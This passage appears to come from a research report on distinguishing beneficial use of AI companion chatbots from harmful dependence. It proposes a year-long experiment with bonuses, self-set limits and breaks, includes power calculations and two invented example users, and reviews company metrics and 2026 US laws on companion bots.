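| Foreseen harmful habit | Cuts back early | Stays lower for a while | Declines | Accurate | Wanting rises, liking may fall | Lower | Accepts |
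| Self-control problem | Cuts back if she plans for the habit | Stays lower only if there is also a habit | Accepts if aware | Too low if unaware | Steady gap | Higher or lower | Accepts, with a limit |
| Wanting without liking | Little change | Rebounds | Accepts if aware | Too low if unaware | Wanting rises, liking doesn't | Higher | Declines, but may relapse |
| Unnoticed displacement | Cuts back early | Stays lower for a while | Declines | Accurate | May rise together | Higher if the loss was large | Accepts, unless the break opened her eyes |

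A user with a foreseen harmful habit knows that the companion damages the rest of her life and accepts this for the sake of the conversations. In unnoticed displacement, the companion replaces other people without the user realising. The wellbeing column compares the user with similar users who kept their companions.

Cutting back before a loss of access is a sign of planning, and people can plan for both good and bad habits. In the earlier example, the shy man and the woman who lost touch with her friends cut back equally, because past use continues to help or harm the rest of their lives after the service closes. Failing to cut back is just as hard to interpret, since smartphone users barely cut back before their bonus began. An announced bonus is still a better test than an announced shutdown, because it gives users no reason to say goodbye.

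If use stays low after a temporary cut ends, the user probably had a habit, because temptation alone would return in full. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts that use will rebound once notifications start again, because sensitization lasts a long time and a short break should hardly weaken the pull. Use may also stay low because the user found she prefers her evenings with less use, so researchers should ask her.

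Limits and forecasts work best together, because limits detect only users who know about their self-control problem, while forecasts detect only the rest. Allcott and colleagues paid their smartphone users for accurate forecasts and reminded them of their recent use, yet people without a bonus or limits still underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Forecasts that are too low month after month are stronger evidence of a self-control problem than a single low forecast, which could result from an event such as a bereavement that might raise anyone's use.

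Some people accept a limit because a researcher offers it or because they haven't thought much about it. To check for this, Allcott and colleagues also asked people to imagine choosing between the bonus for cutting back and a fixed payment equal to what they expected to earn from it. Someone content with her use should take the fixed payment, which gives her the same money without requiring her to change. But 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut back.

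The gap between wanting and liking can widen without sensitization. Stigler and Becker's heroin user also gets less from each dose and takes more, and he might have foreseen this. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by sadness at parting, which rose mostly when people were about to lose access. Asking people at random moments how much they want to open the app would avoid that timing problem.

Wellbeing can fall when a chatbot is taken away, even if the person's habit was harmful. The woman in the earlier example with a temptation of 1.4 damages the rest of her life by overusing the chatbot, but she is still better off with it than without it. Researchers who only took the chatbot away would conclude that it was good for her and miss the overuse. They therefore need to compare usual use with both reduced use and no use.

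The offer to restore a user's access to a companion should take effect a week after it is made. A user with a self-control problem may then ask for a limit on her use, even though she would accept unlimited access if she could start chatting that night.

### Pairs that no single measure separates

| Pair | Why one measure isn't enough | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial habit and foreseen harmful habit | The two users behave alike, and both are worse off without the companion | Following people from before they start |
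| Either of those and a self-control problem | Limits miss unaware users and forecasts miss aware ones | Limits and forecasts together |
| Foreseen harmful habit and wanting without liking | Liking can fall in both | Limits and forecasts together |
| Foreseen harmful habit and unnoticed displacement | Past use harms both users, and both are content to continue | Asking what they expect from a break |

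Even all seven measures together might not separate a beneficial habit from a harmful one whose harm the user foresaw. Both users are better off than if they had never started, so this matters less than it seems to for judging retention. The difference matters more if the company closes, because only the user with the harmful habit is left with lasting damage.

To distinguish foreseen harm from unnoticed displacement, researchers could ask a user before a break from the companion how much more time she expects to spend with other people, then measure the change. If she spends two more hours a week with others and had predicted two, she knew how much of that time the companion was displacing, but if she had predicted none, she hadn't noticed the displacement.

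### A study that would fill the table

Researchers could adapt the smartphone experiment for people who already use companions. They would recruit equal numbers of people who had used one for less than six months, six months to two years, and more than two years. Each person would have a 50% chance of getting a bonus for using the companion less and, separately, a 50% chance of getting a tool for setting time limits.

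| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An app logs everyone's use, and everyone answers two surveys |
| 2 | People forecast their use for money and learn whether they will get the bonus; the limit tool starts working |
| 3–5 | The bonus runs |
| 6–8 | The bonus has ended, but the limits remain |
| 9–11 | Half of those willing to stop completely, chosen at random, take a paid break |
| 12 | They can have the companion back, with or without a limit |

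The second month shows whether people plan for their habit, and months 6 to 8 show how long the effect of the bonus lasts. The break lasts three months because the harmed user in the earlier example takes that long to pass her old level of wellbeing. It covers only people who volunteer to stop, so evidence about everyone else would have to come from the bonus and the limits, which require less of people.

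Every month, people would complete the scales that Kirk and colleagues used for wellbeing, loneliness, social connection, and depression and anxiety. They would also record their in-person contact in short daily surveys for a week, which should be more accurate than the single question in the Character.AI follow-up.

The study would also follow about 500 people who had recently quit, using the same surveys. This would show whether people who leave are doing better or worse than those who stay, though not how quitting affects them. For the same reason, anyone who quit during the study would continue to be surveyed.

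Companion use is harder to log than social media use. Allcott and colleagues' app recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen, but not what people were reading or writing. It ran only on Android phones, since Apple doesn't let outside developers build the same functions. A companion user could also switch to a laptop or another companion. Researchers would therefore need users to share conversation times from their accounts, including those with other companies.

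Finding participants could be harder still. About 26,000 people clicked on the smartphone study's advertisements, and 2,053 reached the point where the bonus and limits began. If 1.5% of those 2,053 had used companions daily, the share that Enock and Margetts found in Britain, the study would have included about 30 daily users. Companies could solve this by inviting a random sample of their users, provided that independent researchers ran the study and could publish whatever they found.

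The smartphone study also shows how to reduce dropout. Participants took two surveys before anyone was assigned to a group, and by then many of the unreliable ones had already left. Those who remained were warned that dropping out later could damage the study and were allowed to leave at that point. Of the 2,053 who went on, 94% finished.

### How many people it would need

To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, with an 80% chance of finding it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

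*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For *d* = 0.10, that is about 1,570. Adjusting for each person's score at the start removes differences that existed before the study. If starting scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the number needed falls by a factor of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, to about 800.

| Effect to detect (SD) | Per group, no starting scores | Per group, with starting scores | Per group to recruit if 20% drop out |
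|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.04 | 9,810 | 5,000 | 6,250 |

To detect an effect of 0.10, the study would recruit 2,000 people. The same 2,000 can test both the bonus and the limits, with half getting each, as long as neither changes the other's effect much. If the 1,000 people offered the bonus cut back by half an hour a day for 12 weeks, each would earn $105 at $2.50 an hour, and the bonuses would cost about $105,000.

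The effect may be smaller than 0.10 SD, since the bonus in Allcott and colleagues' experiment raised wellbeing by 0.09 SD and the limits raised it by 0.04 SD. A study with 2,000 recruits would therefore probably miss any effect of the limits on wellbeing, so the limits would be useful mainly for measuring self-control problems. Averaging several monthly surveys would help if the effect stayed the same from month to month. With three surveys that all correlate at 0.7, the number of people needed per group falls from 800 to about 490.

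Testing whether the effect changes with tenure requires far more participants. If researchers split the sample into newer and longer-standing users, they could reliably detect a 0.20 SD difference between the halves, but detecting a 0.10 SD difference would require four times as many participants. Comparing the 500 quitters with the users who got neither the bonus nor the limits could detect a gap of about 0.14 SD, after 20% dropout in both groups.

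### Two users with the same retention

Ruth and Owen are invented participants. Both have used the same companion every day for two years, averaging 90 minutes a day, so they look identical in the company's retention figures. In the study, both get the bonus and the limit tool, and both later agree to the three-month break. The wellbeing scores are averages of several monthly surveys.

| | Ruth | Owen |
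|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the study, minutes a day | 88 | 55 |
| Response to the announcement of the bonus | None | None |
| Minutes a day after the bonus ended | 87 | 60 |
| Self-set limit | None | 60 minutes, kept for six months |
| Change in liking (0–100 scale) | +2 | −6 |
| Change in wanting (0–100 scale) | +1 | +5 |
| Wellbeing at usual use (0–100 scale) | 64 | 55 |
| Wellbeing while using less | 62 | 61 |
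| Wellbeing at the end of the break | 54 | 51 |
| In-person contact, usual use and less use | 8 and 8 hours a week | 3 and 6 hours a week |
| Offered the companion back | Accepts | Accepts, with the limit |

Ruth's continued use indicates benefit. She uses the companion about as much as she expects to, doesn't want a limit, enjoys it as much as ever and feels worse without it. When she used it less, she didn't spend more time with other people. She could have a harmful habit that she foresaw and accepted, but even then she would have had good reason to keep the companion.

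Owen is the mixed case. He uses the companion for 35 minutes a day more than he expects to, but he also chose a limit and kept it for months. He feels best at an hour a day and sees his friends twice as much as he used to. If dependence means use beyond what a person would choose in advance, he is dependent for about the last half-hour. But he feels worse with no companion than he did at 90 minutes, so it still seems to do him more good than harm, and he should keep both the companion and the limit.

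The conclusion about Owen is less certain than the one about Ruth. Some of the damage from his past use may not have faded after three months, so the score of 51 may understate how he would feel in the long run. If his wellbeing rose above 61 after six months without the companion, he would be better off giving it up. The changes in liking and wanting suggest he may be starting to want the companion more while enjoying it less, but shifts of 5 or 6 points in one person could easily be chance.

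### What companies could report

Companies already know when people use their products, which settings they change, and when they cancel and come back. They usually don't know whether people want to use the product less, but they could find out with one survey question. These data would be much more informative than retention.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
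| Retention by wish to use less | Ask users at month 3 if they want to use it less, then see who is active at month 12 | They stayed but cut back |
| Limits set and overridden | Share of users who set a limit, and share of days on which they override it | A bad night when they needed company |
| Use after attempts to quit | Share of people who delete their account or cancel but return within 30 days, and how much they then use it | A discount or a restored feature |
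| Late-night use | Share of time spent between midnight and 5 a.m., compared with the same users' earlier pattern | Shift work, or insomnia they already had |

The first figure can differ between products with the same retention. In this hypothetical example, each product has 1,000 users at month 3, 200 of whom want to use it less.

| | Product A, still active at month 12 | Product B, still active at month 12 |
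|---|---|---|
| 800 content with their use | 400 (50%) | 340 (42.5%) |
| 200 who wanted to use it less | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 440 (44%) |

Suppose most people who want to use Product A less end up leaving, while people who want to use Product B less are more likely to stay than those who are happy with their use. The pattern for Product B is a warning sign, but the company should then check how many minutes the people who stay spend on it. Someone who wanted to cut down from two hours to one and did so is a success.

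If a high share of companion users wanted to cut down, that would suggest overuse, but it wouldn't prove that they would be better off without the companion. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, more than half of people felt they used their smartphones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Yet most said their phones made their lives better, and only 19% said worse.

Companies could also manipulate the figures, for example by hiding the limit tool or making accounts hard to delete. An outside auditor would need to check where the settings are and how the company worded its question.

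### Privacy, children and people in crisis

These figures can be collected without reading any conversations, but a record of when someone chats at night and how often they have tried to leave is still sensitive. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has warned that companies may sell the personal information people share with companions or exploit it in unexpected ways. Companies would be especially tempted to exploit a list of users who keep failing to quit, because they could send those users a discount the next time they cancel. Companies should publish only totals for large groups and keep individual records away from marketing and product teams.

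Reporting separate figures for children creates another privacy problem, because companies must first find out which users are children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's proposed rules for doing this allow facial analysis and government identification but reject a user's own statement of age. The rules also allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, which would suit this purpose better.

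A trial involving children would need their agreement as well as their parents'. But parents shouldn't see the individual results, since a teenager may be using a companion to talk about abuse at home or about being gay. Children also shouldn't be offered large payments, which they might feel unable to refuse. Surveys and comparisons between age groups are safer places to start.

People who are suicidal or otherwise in crisis shouldn't join an experiment that encourages them to give up something they may be relying on. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout their month-long trial, and a year-long study would need to do the same. If a participant's condition worsened, she should be able to return to her companion at once and still receive the full bonus, so she wouldn't have to choose between support and money. Doctors shouldn't use an average result from healthier users to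 decide whether a suicidal patient should stop using a companion.

### What American law requires in late 2026

No American law or federal inquiry in force in late 2026 appears to require companies to publish the figures proposed here. The nearest thing is a confidential inquiry that the FTC opened in September 2025 into Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It is a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose, though companies must answer. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks each company for monthly figures from January 2022 onwards, broken down by age group. They include

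- daily and monthly active users, subscribers and new subscribers
- the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions per day, minutes per session, and minutes per day and month

The FTC could use the subscriber numbers to calculate churn. If a company had 100,000 subscribers at the end of March, gained 8,000 in April and ended April with 102,000, then 6,000 people left, or 6%. The FTC could not calculate a retention curve, because it would not know how long those people had been subscribers. It also could not tell from the 95th percentile whether the same people were the heaviest users every month.

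Other parts of the order relate more directly to dependence. The FTC lists "extended or excessive use" as a possible negative impact and asks for all research into such impacts. It also asks for any research on what makes people chat more often or for longer, including tests of different product versions. This research could show how hard a company had worked to raise engagement, and so how far to trust its retention as evidence of benefit. The companies must report how many people in each age group opted in to protective settings such as time limits. They must also provide any internal figures on what time of day minors use the product.

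In its order, the FTC doesn't specifically ask whether users want to cut down, how often they override limits, or what happens after they try to quit. It will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

State companion chatbot laws focus on dangers other than dependence. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that laws were in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and that nine more states' laws would follow in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most also require extra protection for minors, which generally includes steps to prevent emotional dependency, but a company could take those steps without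 measuring dependence.

Starting 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for stopping chatbots from discussing suicide with users. The reports may include only this information, so they can't include retention or failed attempts to quit. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, but the final law includes neither provision.

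A second California law, Adam's Law, brought back audits when the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It covers only children, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit children to assess a new chatbot's risks to them before releasing it and to submit to independent audits. Audit reports that reach the attorney general are confidential, but GovBuddy's summary says the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits from 2028. The law doesn't list retention or dependence among the things companies must publish.

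Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits may protect children, but they can't be used to measure self-control problems, because the children don't choose them. By 2028, companies must also test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. These tests are more useful for measurement, since they would help show whether users who set few limits are content or can't find the settings.

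Adults get much less attention. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (2026), Xin, Shen and colleagues at Fudan University conclude that existing law and bargaining with industry have held back American efforts to regulate emotional addiction to chatbots or to intervene deeply on behalf of all users. They argue that companions can gradually erode people's ability to decide for themselves, so a single disclosure at the start isn't enough. Asking users to forecast their use and letting them set their own limits would test that argument directly, since a user who is losing control should increasingly underestimate her use, ask for limits, or both.

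In October 2026, New York went further on product design with a law that restricts twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Such laws could produce evidence even without a reporting duty. Once California's limits take effect, researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18. They could have done the same when Character.AI banned minors, but this time they have several months to survey both groups beforehand.
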